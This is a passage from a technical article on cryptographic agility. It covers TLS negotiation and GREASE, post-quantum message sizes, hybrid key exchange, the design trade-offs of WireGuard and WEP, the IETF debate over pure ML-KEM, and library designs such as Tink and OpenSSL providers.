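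The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.org into network addresses, and DNSSEC adds signatures to its answers. Computers that check these signatures can include in their queries a list of the signature algorithms they support, so domain operators can count how many queries come from computers that support a new algorithm. The count covers only computers that send this list. Housley accepts that knowledge of uptake will always be imperfect, so an operator can never be completely sure that dropping an old algorithm will cause no failures.

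### When new values break the connection

Negotiation works only if old software ignores values it doesn't recognise. TLS requires this, but a server that breaks the rule can run for years without trouble because no client sends it an unknown value. When a client then offers a new version or algorithm, the server rejects the whole ClientHello, even though the client also offered options the server supports.

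TLS clients used to state the highest version they supported, and a server that supported only an older version was supposed to reply with that one. Many servers instead rejected any version number higher than their own. Some clients responded to such failures by retrying with the new feature turned off, so attackers could easily turn it off themselves by blocking the first attempt. For this reason, Rescorla advises against retrying.

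The designers of TLS 1.3 also had to deal with middleboxes, which are devices between the client and the server, such as firewalls, that inspect traffic. Field measurements cited by Rescorla found that "a significant number" of them misbehaved when a client and server negotiated TLS 1.3. The designers responded by making the new protocol look like the old one:

- The old version field in both the ClientHello and the ServerHello always contains the number for TLS 1.2. The real versions are in an extension, an optional field that old servers should ignore.
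- The client can send a session number that TLS 1.3 doesn't need, and the server copies it into its reply.
- Both computers can send a dummy message left over from TLS 1.2, which the other side ignores.
- A request to retry has the same format as a ServerHello, and the client recognises it by a special value in place of the random number.

Together, these changes make the handshake look like the resumption of an earlier TLS 1.2 session. According to Ahmad, incompatible old equipment delayed TLS 1.3 for years, but by January 2025 more than 93% of Cloudflare's visitors were using it. The changes also made the protocol less tidy. The version field no longer gives the version, and future implementations have to keep imitating TLS 1.2 for as long as such middleboxes remain in use.

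*Applying Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility (GREASE) to TLS Extensibility* (Benjamin, 2020) describes a way to find servers that fail on unknown values earlier. It compares an unused protocol feature to a joint that rusts shut, so GREASE keeps the feature in use. It reserves 16 values, from 0x0A0A to 0xFAFA, that will never stand for a real cipher suite, group, signature algorithm, extension or version. A client picks some of them at random and adds them to its lists. A correct server ignores them and chooses a real option. A faulty server fails, and its programmers are likely to notice at once if a popular browser can't connect.

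The method requires almost no new code. If a server selects a GREASE value, the client ends the connection, as it already must for any other unknown choice. Clients choose the values at random so that programmers won't write a special rule to ignore one of them. But if a client changes the values' positions on every connection, a faulty server may fail only sometimes, and automatic retries can hide the fault. Benjamin therefore suggests that clients balance variety with consistency, for example by keeping the same arrangement for a whole software release. He also advises against retrying without GREASE when a connection fails.

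Ahmad credits GREASE with greatly reducing the problem but gives no figure. Cloudflare still found a handful of servers that failed when it offered nonexistent key-exchange algorithms. These servers accepted the connection if the algorithm was elliptic-curve Diffie-Hellman and otherwise rejected it without looking for another option on the list.

### Larger post-quantum messages

GREASE tests whether servers ignore unknown values. Post-quantum groups exposed other faults because they make messages longer. A network packet typically carries up to 1,500 bytes. A ClientHello used to fit in one packet, but with a hybrid key share it often needs two.

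The resulting failures can occur before negotiation begins. In October 2023, a message on the mailing list of the web server nginx, *Compatibility of X25519Kyber768 ClientHello*, explained why clients with an early hybrid group couldn't connect to www.paypal.cn. The clients also offered TLS 1.2 and TLS 1.3 without the hybrid, which the server could have used. But the server didn't handle a ClientHello that arrived in two parts, and it failed before reading the whole list.

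The two packets can also arrive in the wrong order. Versa Networks, which makes firewalls, reported that its products dropped connections from Chrome 124, Edge 124 and later versions of both browsers when this happened. The company told affected users to turn off the post-quantum option and released a fix in March 2025. Until they installed it, those users could connect but had lost the option's protection against someone recording the traffic. Ahmad describes the same fault in servers that failed only when the network lost the first packet, which makes it hard to reproduce in a test.

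Cloudflare's scans found that about 0.34% of origin servers were incompatible with a post-quantum key share in the ClientHello. Only 0.02% consistently failed because the message was split. The other 0.32% didn't handle retries properly and rejected the second ClientHello, a fault unrelated to the size of the first message or the choice of group. TLS 1.3 had required support for retries since its first version, but ordinary clients could usually guess a group that the server supported, so the fault probably had few chances to appear. Servers using the TLS library rustls had this fault until version 0.21.7.

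These percentages are small, but they understate the work involved. Some websites use several servers behind one address, so the same site may accept one post-quantum connection and fail on the next. The fault may also be in a firewall that belongs to neither the client nor the website, so neither can repair it.

Certificates are likely to cause more trouble. A typical website visit involves five signatures and two public keys. If all of these used ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of NIST's new signature standard, they would add 14,724 bytes. In an experiment, Cloudflare saw missing requests rise when certificate chains grew beyond about 10 kilobytes and again beyond about 30, which suggests that some clients or middleboxes can't handle chains that large. Ahmad prefers to give a server several certificates and let TLS negotiate which one to send, so that only clients that support the larger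 signatures receive them.

### Signatures that nobody negotiates

Negotiation requires the two parties to be in contact. A phone maker signs a software update once for millions of phones, some of which may be switched off or may not have been updated for years, so it can't ask each phone which algorithms it supports. A phone without code for a new algorithm will reject an update signed only with that algorithm, even if the update contains the missing code.

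Network operators use certificates in the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) to show which internet addresses they may announce. Operators anywhere may need to check any of its signatures, so all implementations have to support the same signature algorithm. The IETF's plan for changing it is to introduce a second algorithm well before phasing out the first.

If 40% of clients and 50% of servers support a new TLS group, and support on each side is independent, 20% of connections can use it immediately and the rest continue with the old group. But if 99% of a million phones can check a new signature algorithm, a maker that signs an update only with that algorithm will leave 10,000 phones unable to install it.

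For signed software, the maker would first need to send out code that can check the new signatures, in an update signed with the old algorithm. It could then sign each update with both algorithms, as Git's plan allows for revisions. The maker can drop the old signature only when every phone it wants to keep supporting can check the new one.

Signing twice protects the phones only once they refuse updates without a new signature. Until then, an attacker who can forge the old signature can leave out the new one. The refusal has to wait until the maker signs everything the new way, including any older software that users may need to reinstall.

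Web certificates combine both situations. A client can tell the server which signature algorithms it accepts in certificates, and a server with two certificates can pick the suitable one. But each certificate depends on others signed earlier by a certification authority (CA), an organisation that vouches for the names in certificates. Housley notes that a signature on an intermediate CA's certificate often has to last for decades. If clients stop accepting its algorithm, all the certificates below it stop working too, whatever algorithms the client and server could negotiate. The root certificate at the top is an exception because clients already hold a copy and don't check the signature on it, although they still rely on its key.

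If someone finds a way to break an algorithm quickly, there may be no time to replace it gradually. Barker and colleagues describe two options. Everyone can switch on an agreed date, or each organisation can pick its own. Either way, anyone who hasn't yet installed the new algorithm loses contact with those who have dropped the old one.

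## How many algorithms a protocol should support

Negotiation lets a protocol support any number of algorithms, and designers disagree about how many it should support. Some want several, so that users can quickly abandon one that fails. Others want one fixed set that changes only with a new version of the protocol. In an email to a web standards mailing list, Steele quoted a description from about 2009 that called these positions "agility" and "the one true cipher suite". Housley's guidelines for IETF protocols warn against both offering too many choices and offering only one.

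### The case for choice

Any algorithm may fail, and the whole Internet can't switch to a replacement at once (Bellovin, *Crypto Agility*, slides, 2016). The old and new algorithms therefore have to work side by side for a while.

This reasoning favors supporting two algorithms during a migration, the outgoing one and its replacement. The case for keeping a spare at all times also assumes that an attack may spread faster than a new algorithm. Housley's account of the move from SHA-1 to SHA-256 supports this assumption. Standards authors and programmers finished their work fairly quickly, but many vendors delivered SHA-256 only in the next release of a product, which customers then had to install and configure. Some consumer hardware never received it. If a new algorithm takes five years to reach users, they can respond quickly to an attack only by switching to one they have already installed.

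Devices also differ in which algorithms suit them. Many small devices have chips that run AES in CCM mode, while GCM mode suits fast servers because they can process parts of a message in parallel. A protocol that allows only one of these modes puts either the small devices or the servers at a disadvantage. Steele gives the example of a small device that already needs SHA-512 for its signatures and has no room for another hash function. A protocol that supports only SHA-256 would exclude it.

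### The case against a long menu

Adam Langley of Google described the drawbacks of supporting many algorithms at a National Academies forum and published his notes on his blog, ImperialViolet, as *Cryptographic Agility* (2016). Google's cryptographic library, BoringSSL, contained 27,000 lines of scripts just to generate fast code for AES-GCM. Other ciphers need their own work, which leaves reviewers less time to look for mistakes in each. More options also create more combinations, any of which may interact badly.

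Old options are also hard to remove. According to Langley, when a browser drops an old cipher and a website stops working, users blame the browser because it changed last, even though the website's owner failed to update the server. Each browser maker therefore has a reason to wait for the others to drop it first. Companies also launch new products that rely on an algorithm close to retirement, because it still works when they test it. Langley found that he could no longer assume that use of an old algorithm would fall if he waited another year.

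Administrators also find it hard to choose well. Housley writes that even skilled administrators can struggle to configure a system to prefer the mandatory algorithms. Bellovin expected most organisations to get negotiation wrong, and pointed out that the IETF had made mistakes with hash functions.

Finally, an attacker may be able to use an option that nobody would choose. Bellovin's example is the "exportable" ciphers in TLS, which had deliberately short keys because the US government once restricted exports of strong encryption. A 40-bit key has about 10^12 possible values, so a machine that tests 10^9 keys a second needs at most about 18 minutes to find it. Years after the restrictions eased, some servers still accepted these ciphers, so attackers could downgrade connections to them.

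Langley counted 25 ciphers and modes that had received TLS identifiers, of which nine were in active use in 2016. He sorted them by the reason for their existence:

| Reason | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Early designs, mostly from the 1990s | 11 | RC4, DES, ciphers with 40-bit keys |
| National standards | 9 | ARIA and SEED (South Korea), Camellia (Japan) |
| Performance on different devices | 5 | AES-GCM, AES-CCM, ChaCha20-Poly1305 |

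Langley considered only the last group reasonable. He thought the national ciphers were generally sound but saw no benefit that would offset the drawbacks of supporting them. Housley is more resigned to programmers implementing national ciphers, because governments that require them create a captive market. He asks only that servers leave them off unless an administrator turns them on.

Langley and Housley both want protocols that can change. Langley distinguishes extensibility, which lets designers add something new without updating every computer at once, from agility, the practice of supporting several algorithms. He wants every protocol to have extensibility, concentrated in a single mechanism that people use often enough to keep it working. For the number of algorithms, he advises "have one option. Maybe two." Housley's ideal is two independent sets of algorithms, both mandatory to implement.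 Their remaining disagreement is about whether the second set has to be there before anyone needs it.

### WireGuard: one set and a new version

WireGuard is a program for encrypted tunnels between computers, such as the one between an employee's laptop and the office network. Donenfeld (2017) described it in *WireGuard* as intentionally lacking agility. It has one key exchange (Curve25519, the elliptic curve behind X25519), one cipher with built-in authentication (ChaCha20-Poly1305), one hash function (BLAKE2s) and one method of deriving keys (HKDF). Donenfeld argued that the long series of TLS vulnerabilities had shown how much complexity comes from offering a choice of algorithms. If researchers break one of WireGuard's algorithms, every computer running it has to update.

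WireGuard's Linux version has fewer than 4,000 lines of code, so one person can realistically read all of it. It is this short partly because its algorithms are fixed, but also because it does without certificates, leaves users to exchange public keys themselves, and merges two layers that the older IPsec system keeps separate.

At the start of a WireGuard handshake, each computer hashes a text that names the algorithms, and the keys depend on the result. Two computers with different sets of algorithms would derive different keys and fail to connect. Because WireGuard has no list of options for an attacker to shorten, the kind of downgrade attack that TLS has to guard against can't happen. In a 2016 comment under LWN's *WireGuard* (2016), WireGuard's author wrote that if the algorithms weakened, the next version would use different ones, and that "there won't ever be agility".

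Suppose a company has 300 laptops that connect to one WireGuard gateway, and researchers find a flaw in ChaCha20. Once a new version of WireGuard exists, the company could run both versions on the gateway, move the laptops in batches, and then shut the old version down. Old and new algorithms would coexist, as they do with negotiation, but an administrator would manage the change by hand. WireGuard doesn't reply to packets that it can't authenticate, so a laptop that missed the update would probably get no error message.

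Like key tables, this is practical because the administrator controls both ends. The strongest argument for WireGuard's design therefore applies to closed groups, not to the web. Even for closed groups, the design has not been tested in the most important way, because WireGuard's developers have not yet had to replace its algorithms.

### TLS 1.3: a shorter menu

TLS has to connect clients and servers that may not have dealt with each other before, so its designers kept negotiation but shortened the list of algorithms in TLS 1.3. That version began with five cipher suites, which use AES-GCM with two key lengths, ChaCha20-Poly1305, and AES-CCM with two tag lengths, all from the group that Langley considered reasonable. An administrator can no longer pick RC4 or a 40-bit cipher for a TLS 1.3 connection. The designers also dropped static RSA key exchange.

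The designers needed a new protocol version to make this cut, just as WireGuard does to change its fixed set of algorithms. A server that also accepts TLS 1.2 still supports the older list for those connections. The new list has also begun to grow, since the registry now includes TLS 1.3 suites built on Chinese and Russian national ciphers. Housley observes that once an algorithm has a specification, programmers implement it and users adopt it. When algorithms are easy to add, the list stays short only if people regularly refuse or retire some of them.

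### WEP: a protocol built around its first cipher

The first Wi-Fi standard, from 1997, had a single encryption scheme, Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP). Housley uses WEP as his main example of the harm caused by supporting only one algorithm, because the designers let that algorithm determine many details of the protocol.

WEP used the cipher RC4, which turns a key into a stream of random-looking bytes and combines them with the message. Two messages encrypted with the same stream reveal information about each other, so each packet needs a different stream. RC4 has no separate input for a packet number, so WEP's designers put a 24-bit number in front of the secret key and used the combination as the RC4 key for that packet. The packet format had room for only this 24-bit number.

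WEP, the original Wi-Fi encryption protocol, puts a public number in front of the secret key for each packet, and only about 16.8 million such numbers exist. A busy network that sends 1,000 packets a second uses them all in less than five hours. If it picks them at random, a repeat becomes likely after about 5,000 packets, or five seconds. Worse, researchers found in 2001 that RC4 leaks the secret part of keys that differ only in a public number at the front, so an eavesdropper who collects enough packets can work it out.

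A longer packet number required a new packet format, and a better cipher required chips that many network cards didn't have. The industry first issued a stopgap, TKIP, which kept RC4 so that people could keep their existing cards. An AES-based scheme came later. Housley attributes much of the effort to the details tied to RC4 and to the wish for backward compatibility.

WEP is stronger evidence against building a protocol around a particular algorithm than against supporting only one. A protocol with one cipher could still have had a version field, a longer packet number, and a clean boundary between the cipher and the packet format. Later Wi-Fi standards use suite identifiers for their authentication and key management methods. An amendment now in development would add post-quantum suites, according to *Post-Quantum Migration of Wi-Fi Key Establishment* (2026), which tests a hybrid design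 for networks without passwords. In those networks, ML-KEM can replace Diffie-Hellman. Networks with passwords need a different kind of post-quantum algorithm that proves knowledge of a password without revealing it, so an unused suite identifier is not enough to migrate them.

WireGuard has some of WEP's weakness. It identifies each computer by its public key, and Donenfeld considered the key's short length, 32 bytes or 44 typed characters, an advantage. The first handshake message is 148 bytes long and has fixed 32-byte fields for public keys. An ML-KEM-768 public key alone is 1,184 bytes, so a post-quantum version that identified computers by such keys would change the message format and every configuration file. Unlike the makers of WEP cards, however, WireGuard's developers can make these changes in software.

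### How WireGuard users add post-quantum protection

A large quantum computer would break Curve25519, letting an attacker decrypt recorded WireGuard traffic. In 2017 Donenfeld considered post-quantum algorithms impractical for WireGuard, so he included an option for computers to share a 32-byte secret in advance, which WireGuard mixes into its keys. An attacker who records the traffic and later breaks Curve25519 would still need this secret to decrypt it. Donenfeld offered the option to "the extremely paranoid" and acknowledged that a secret shared by a whole group is awkward to manage and easier to steal.

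WireGuard's *Known Limitations* page now recommends running a separate post-quantum handshake and putting its result into the pre-shared key slot. Rosenpass, an add-on announced by Varner (2023), does this every two minutes, about as often as WireGuard starts a new session, and needs no change to the Linux kernel. According to NLnet's website, Rosenpass combines two post-quantum key-establishment methods. It makes connecting slightly slower but doesn't slow the traffic afterwards.

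The VPN company Mullvad built its own version and announced in *Quantum-resistant tunnels are now the default on desktop* that its 2025.2 release had completed the change on desktop. Its tool normally combines ML-KEM with Classic McEliece, an older post-quantum method. Chipp.in reported that Mullvad had earlier replaced Kyber, the draft form of ML-KEM, with the final standard. That replacement required no update to WireGuard itself. ExpressVPN designed another addition, according to TechRadar's *ExpressVPN adds WireGuard to support industry transition to post-quantum VPNs*.

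WireGuard's own code has stayed small, as Donenfeld wanted, but the choice of algorithms has moved into the software around it. Mullvad's tool offers four key-establishment options and still supports three more that its documentation calls obsolete. Langley complained of the same pattern in TLS. The designs also differ from company to company, and their code is outside the 4,000 lines that made WireGuard easy to check. WireGuard still compares well with WEP, because its one general-purpose slot let users add protection against an attack that its fixed algorithms can't resist.

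### A small main set and a tested backup

Housley's two independent sets of algorithms are a compromise between a fixed suite and a long list of options. Everyone installs a primary and a secondary set, normally uses the primary, and switches if it fails. This helps only if a single attack can't break both.

A protocol that supports many algorithms can still lose all of them to one attack. The original TLS 1.3 standard had ten key-exchange groups, five based on elliptic curves and five on ordinary Diffie-Hellman, and a large quantum computer would break all ten. Similarly, ML-KEM-1024 is a poor backup for ML-KEM-768. Its wider security margin helps if attacks improve a little, but a fundamental flaw in the method would affect both.

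Suppose that each of two algorithms has a 5% chance of failing within twenty years. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. If the same discovery would break both, the chance remains 5%, and the second algorithm adds code but no safety. Nobody can measure the real probabilities, but designers can at least choose algorithms that rely on different mathematical problems.

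The backup matters more now because, as Cloudflare notes, the industry has largely settled on ML-KEM for post-quantum key establishment. In March 2025 NIST chose HQC as a second method in case someone finds a weakness in ML-KEM. ML-KEM depends on lattices, while HQC depends on error-correcting codes, which people normally use to repair data damaged in transmission. HQC deliberately adds errors to a message, and only the holder of the private key can easily remove them. Anthropic's lattice papers of November 2026 give a concrete reason to want a backup that doesn't depend on lattices.

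Different algorithms can still fail together. Two algorithms that take their random numbers from the same faulty generator may both produce predictable keys. Programmers who write both for the same library may make the same mistake in both. ML-KEM and HQC both use repeating mathematical structure to shorten their keys, so their differences reduce the risk of a shared failure but don't eliminate it.

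An unused backup has other weaknesses. Its code may contain faults that no user has had the chance to report, and nobody knows how networks will treat its messages. Servers' faulty handling of TLS retries probably went unnoticed for lack of use. HQC would strain networks more than ML-KEM. At the strength of ML-KEM-768, HQC's public key is about 4,500 bytes and its ciphertext about 9,000, together roughly six times as much data as with ML-KEM-768.

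Housley therefore requires people to use all the mandatory algorithms routinely, but admits that this is hard if each needs its own credentials. A web company could send 1% of its connections through a backup key exchange without new credentials, because both computers create fresh keys for each connection anyway. A backup signature scheme, however, would require a second certificate from an authority whose own signatures clients can check. Housley also found that the advice administrators receive on switching algorithms is improvised or missing, so an organisation needs to practise switching as well as using the backup algorithms.

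### Hybrids: two algorithms at once

A hybrid uses the second algorithm all the time. In TLS, the group X25519MLKEM768 combines an old key exchange with a new one in these steps:

- The client creates a fresh key pair for each algorithm and sends both public keys, 1,184 bytes for ML-KEM-768 and 32 bytes for X25519.
- The server uses the ML-KEM key to produce a 32-byte secret and a 1,088-byte ciphertext from which only the client can recover it. The server sends the ciphertext along with its own 32-byte X25519 share.
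- Both computers now have an ML-KEM secret and an X25519 secret. They join the two end to end, ML-KEM first, and feed the result into HKDF, which TLS uses to derive its working keys.

HKDF's output should look random to anyone who lacks either half of the input. An attacker therefore has to break both exchanges to read the traffic:

| What an attacker can do | X25519 alone | ML-KEM-768 alone | Hybrid |
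|---|---|---|---|
| Run a large quantum computer | Broken | Secure | Secure |
| Use a new attack on ML-KEM with an ordinary computer | Secure | Broken | Secure |
| Both | Broken | Broken | Broken |

The last row is the reason a hybrid doesn't replace a backup such as HQC. Once large quantum computers exist, X25519 adds no security and the connection depends on ML-KEM alone. Mullvad combines ML-KEM with Classic McEliece, which like HQC relies on error-correcting codes, so an attacker who breaks ML-KEM still has a second post-quantum problem to solve. Classic McEliece's public key is about half a megabyte, which is tolerable for a VPN that stays connected for hours but not for a web page.

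The best-known argument for hybrids is the breaking of SIKE, a post-quantum candidate based on maps between elliptic curves, called isogenies. NIST moved SIKE into the fourth round of its competition in July 2022. At the end of that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack, using a theorem from 1997, that broke it in an hour on a laptop. The attack relied on extra points on the curves that SIKE's users sent each other, so it didn't break every isogeny scheme.

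In 2019, Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE combined with X25519 on real TLS connections. After SIKE was broken in 2022, anyone who had recorded those connections could recover the SIKE half of the secret, but would still have had to break X25519 to decrypt them. If the companies had used SIKE alone, a laptop could have decrypted the recordings. The episode is evidence that a hybrid limits the damage when a new algorithm fails. It is much weaker evidence of how likely ML-KEM is to fail, because cryptographers have studied lattices for longer and many more have tried to break lattice schemes.

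A hybrid can also protect against some programming errors. If a faulty ML-KEM implementation leaks its secret, X25519 still protects the connection. If the fault lets an attacker take over the computer, the hybrid doesn't help, and its additional code gives attackers another place to look for such faults.

### What the larger messages cost

The table gives the bytes each side sends for the key exchange alone. The hybrid figures follow the IETF standard that defines the hybrids.

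| Key exchange | Client | Server | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X25519 | 32 | 32 | 64 |
| ML-KEM-512 | 800 | 768 | 1,568 |
| ML-KEM-768 | 1,184 | 1,088 | 2,272 |
| X25519MLKEM768 | 1,216 | 1,120 | 2,336 |
| ML-KEM-1024 | 1,568 | 1,568 | 3,136 |
| SecP384r1MLKEM1024 (with an older elliptic curve) | 1,665 | 1,665 | 3,330 |

Almost all the growth comes from ML-KEM. X25519 accounts for 64 of the hybrid's 2,336 bytes, or less than 3%. In the handshakes that *PQC Migration* (2026) profiled, where both computers present certificates, the hybrid version totaled 6,646 bytes, so X25519 made up about 1%.

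A few extra bytes can still push a ClientHello into a second packet. In the test setup of *Quantum-Ready Secure WAN* (2026), one packet could carry at most 1,436 bytes. The ClientHello sizes in *PQC Migration* imply about 250 bytes of content besides the public keys. With that much other content, a hybrid ClientHello would be 1,466 bytes and need two packets, while one with ML-KEM-768 alone would be 1,434 bytes and just fit in one. Browsers usually send well over 250 bytes, so in practice they need two packets either way.

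Small devices have tighter limits. Matter is a standard for smart-home devices such as lamps and locks, many of which communicate over a slow wireless network called Thread. *Post-Quantum Session Establishment for Matter over Thread* (2026) found that a hybrid of ML-KEM-768 and an elliptic-curve key exchange makes the first two handshake messages 1,359 and 1,864 bytes long, while Matter allows at most 1,178. Removing the elliptic-curve share would save only 65 bytes in each, so both would still be too long. A full post-quantum handshake, which also uses post-quantum signatures, takes 22.8 kilobytes in 244 radio frames, 14 times the present size.

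The paper's workable design with the lowest overhead uses the smaller ML-KEM-512 in a hybrid, keeps today's certificates, and stores one side's certificates from an earlier connection. Matter can already carry its messages, which are 975, 1,026 and 619 bytes long. But some national guidance recommends ML-KEM-768 or stronger, and ML-KEM-768 increases the second message to 1,346 bytes. Makers who follow the guidance would have to change how Matter carries messages before they could switch algorithms.

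### Objections to hybrids and the official positions

*Quantum-Resistant Networks* (Bertino, Kompella and colleagues, 2026) endorses the principle that a hybrid stays secure unless both parts fail, but warns that hybrids are more complex, harder to analyse, and dependent on parts of comparable strength. Programmers have to maintain and test two algorithms plus the code that joins them. If they join the secrets incorrectly, for example by leaving one out of the key derivation, the connection may still work and nobody will notice that it has lost the protection of one algorithm.

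Critics also object that a hybrid leads to a second migration. When large quantum computers arrive, X25519 will no longer be useful, and organisations will have to move again, to a post-quantum algorithm alone. In TLS that second step should be fairly easy, because a server only needs to prefer another group, and it isn't urgent, because X25519 adds little computation or data. The objection is stronger for devices whose owners can't easily update them, and for signatures. A hybrid signature needs two keys and two signatures, often in certificates that last for years. It also brings less benefit, since post-quantum signatures are less urgent than post-quantum key exchanges.

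This dispute has held up a standard. The IETF has published X25519MLKEM768, and its TLS working group has been considering a specification for ML-KEM alone. The group reported on the IETF TLS mailing list that a consultation ending in November 2025 had produced no consensus to publish the text "as is". A second consultation followed in February 2026. The chairs declared consensus in April, a participant complained to them on the same list, and a third consultation ended in July. The IETF as a whole then took comments until 13 August, according to *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (2026).

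Lee (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, opposed the document on using ML-KEM alone because a hybrid adds only 32 bytes and less than a millisecond of computing. Dukhovni (2026) replied that the IETF would publish the document for information and mark the option as not recommended, so it would only give people who choose ML-KEM alone a stable description of how to use it. Housley's observation that programmers tend to implement whatever has a specification weakens that defence. However, vendors whose customers demand ML-KEM alone may well build it without an agreed specification, and their products might then not work together.

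The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein, a leading opponent of the document, went further. In a formal complaint published on cr.yp.to (2026), he alleged that the NSA was trying to "buy IETF endorsement of weakened cryptography" and that the chairs had made false claims of consensus. The chairs acknowledged in November 2025 that they lacked consensus, which suggests that the result wasn't certain from the start, but doesn't settle whether their later declaration was fair.

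Government agencies also disagree about hybrids. The NSA's rules for US national security systems specify ML-KEM-1024, and the agency has said it trusts the algorithm enough not to require a hybrid. NIST regards hybrids as a temporary measure. It allows them if at least one part is an approved algorithm, and leaves the decision to users. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and its French counterpart, ANSSI, recommend hybrids for key establishment because the post-quantum algorithms are still new. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre accepts them as an interim step if the system can later move easily to post-quantum algorithms alone.

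The agencies weigh the same two risks differently. A hybrid protects against an unexpected failure of ML-KEM, while ML-KEM alone avoids extra code and a later migration. For key establishment in TLS, the European recommendation is stronger at present, because a hybrid adds little overhead and traffic that someone records today can't be encrypted again. The disagreement also lengthens the list of options that Langley wanted to keep short, since a company that sells the same firewall to the US military and the German government may have to support both ML-KEM-1024 alone and a hybrid.

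## Software and hardware that let an algorithm be changed

A company can switch to a new algorithm only if its programs and devices can run it, even if the protocol supports it. Programmers may have named the old algorithm directly in the code, or a manufacturer may have built it into a chip. The work needed to replace an algorithm depends largely on how many parts of the system rely on details specific to it.

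### Application, interface, provider and policy

Barker and colleagues describe a software design with four parts:

- The application does the user's work, such as sending email.
- The cryptographic application programming interface (API) is the set of calls that the application can make, such as "encrypt" or "sign".
- The provider carries out those calls. It may be a software library or a separate device.
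- The policy, which the system administrator sets, says which algorithms the system allows.

If a cryptographic interface has sensible defaults, a program can use almost the same call for AES-GCM and AES-CCM, and that call may later work for a third cipher.

The policy lets an administrator retire an algorithm while its code is still installed. Suppose a provider supports Triple DES but the policy doesn't allow it for new data. A program that tries to encrypt with Triple DES through the provider gets an error, but decryption can still work, so people can read their stored files and old emails. A single policy change applies to every program that uses the interface. The policy doesn't affect a program that contains its own copy of Triple DES, so somebody has to find that program and change it separately.

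### Two programs that sign payroll records

Suppose two programs sign payroll records so that an auditor can check them later. The first names its algorithms and sets aside exactly 20 bytes for the hash, the length of SHA-1's output:

```
digest    = SHA1(record)
signature = RSA_SIGN(private_key, digest)
save(record, digest[20 bytes], signature[256 bytes])
```

The second passes the record to the provider with a key handle, which is a name that refers to a key without revealing it:

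```
result = sign(key = "payroll", data = record)
save(record, result.signature, result.key_version)
```

The provider looks up the algorithm assigned to the "payroll" key. The company then replaces SHA-1 with SHA-256, which has a 32-byte output, and keeps RSA.

| What may have to change | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Programmers replace the SHA-1 call wherever it occurs, then rebuild and reinstall the program | Nothing |
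| Database | The hash column grows to 32 bytes, and a new column records which function produced each hash | Nothing |
| Messages to other programs | The format changes, and every receiver needs an update first | The format stays the same, but the receiver's provider must support SHA-256 |
| Keys | The same RSA key can stay in use | An administrator creates a new version of the "payroll" key |
| Tests | Tests that expect 20 bytes or a particular hash fail | Tests that sign a record and then check it still pass |

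If the first program switches to SHA-256 before its receivers do, a receiver that expects the old format will read the first 20 bytes of the new hash as the whole hash and the other 12 as the start of the signature. Cutting the SHA-256 output to 20 bytes would make it fit, but an attacker could then find two records with the same shortened hash in about 2^80 attempts. The receivers would also still compute SHA-1 and reject every new record.

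Replacing RSA with the post-quantum scheme ML-DSA is harder for both programs. The first needs a different function, a new key and a much wider signature column. The second can keep the same function call, but if its database column holds only 256 bytes, it can't save an ML-DSA signature, which takes at least 2,420 bytes. Barker and colleagues advise designers not to build assumptions about particular algorithms into memory and storage, which here means using a variable-length signature column. The auditor also needs the new public key, even if the interface hides the algorithm from the program.

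### Tink: asking for a security property

Google's open-source library Tink works much like the second program. Google's *What is Tink?* gives the example of code that encrypts a user's ID number before storing it in a browser cookie. The code accepts any "Aead", Tink's name for a cipher that encrypts and authenticates. Every Aead must give a different result each time it encrypts the same ID, so that nobody can match two cookies by comparing them. Requiring AES-GCM would be needlessly strict, and a "DeterministicAead", which gives the same result each time, would be unsafe here.

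Tink stores keys in a keyset, a group of keys for the same purpose, and records each key's algorithm and parameters alongside it. To change ciphers, an administrator adds a key for the new cipher and makes it the primary key. Tink then encrypts new data with that key and keeps the older ones to decrypt old data. In a service that runs on many servers, the administrator should add the key to every server before making it primary, because a server without it couldn't decrypt data that the others encrypt with it.

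This works only if every Aead has the properties that programs rely on. Google reports that users often ask it to add algorithms that are "not quite" an Aead. If Google added them, code that accepts any Aead could become insecure, and a reviewer would have to trace which cipher each program receives. Tink therefore gives up some flexibility. It doesn't offer AES-CCM as an Aead, for instance, which could exclude small devices whose chips run that mode.

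### OpenSSL: replacing the provider

OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, lets administrators replace the code that carries out an algorithm. Since version 3.0, it has supplied its algorithms through modules called providers. A program asks the library to fetch an algorithm, and the library looks for it in the providers it has loaded. According to OpenSSL's *README PROVIDERS*, an administrator can list providers in a configuration file, so the program doesn't have to change. A third party can also add a provider, according to *ossl-guide-libcrypto-introduction*, for a hardware security module (HSM), a device that stores keys and performs operations with them. If two providers offer the same algorithm, a program can specify which one to use.

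The default provider, which contains most of OpenSSL's algorithms, loads automatically only if nothing has yet tried to load another provider, according to OpenSSL's *OSSL_PROVIDER-default*. An administrator who adds a provider for an HSM can easily forget to list the default one, which may leave programs without algorithms they need.

Replacing a provider changes which implementation of an algorithm runs, but a program that requests SHA-1 still gets SHA-1. The default provider in OpenSSL 4.0 includes ML-KEM and ML-DSA alongside SHA-1, Triple DES and MD5. Providers therefore make it easier to add algorithms, but retiring one still requires a policy or changes to the programs that use it.

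OpenSSL's developers have also had to replace the mechanism that lets algorithms be changed. Before providers, "engines" connected the library to outside cryptographic hardware and software (Help Net Security, *OpenSSL 4.0.0 release cuts deprecated protocols and gains post-quantum support*). OpenSSL (2025) warned that programs using the engine interface would fail to compile against version 4.0 with the default settings. That version was released without engines on 14 April 2026 (OpenSSL, 2026). A hardware maker with an engine had to write a provider to support the new version.

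### Seven dimensions of agility in an interface

In June 2026, Rameshan and Messmer of IBM Research in Zurich published a method for comparing cryptographic interfaces in *An Assessment Framework for Application-Level Cryptographic Agility*. The oldest kind of interface has a separate function for each algorithm. In their example, a single call in the Go programming language that signs with RSA fixes six decisions: the algorithm, the hash function, how the program handles the key, the length of the salt (random data mixed into the signature), the source of randomness and the signature's encoding. The work of migrating grows with the number of calls multiplied by the number of differences between the old and new algorithms, so a company with 200 such calls and four differences could face up to 800 edits.

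The framework scores an interface from 0 to 4 on seven dimensions:

| Dimension | What it measures | Level 0 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation coupling | What a program must know about the algorithm to encrypt or sign | Each algorithm has its own function | The program supplies only the data |
| Creation coupling | What it must know to create a key | It names the algorithm and its parameters | The system works everything out from context |
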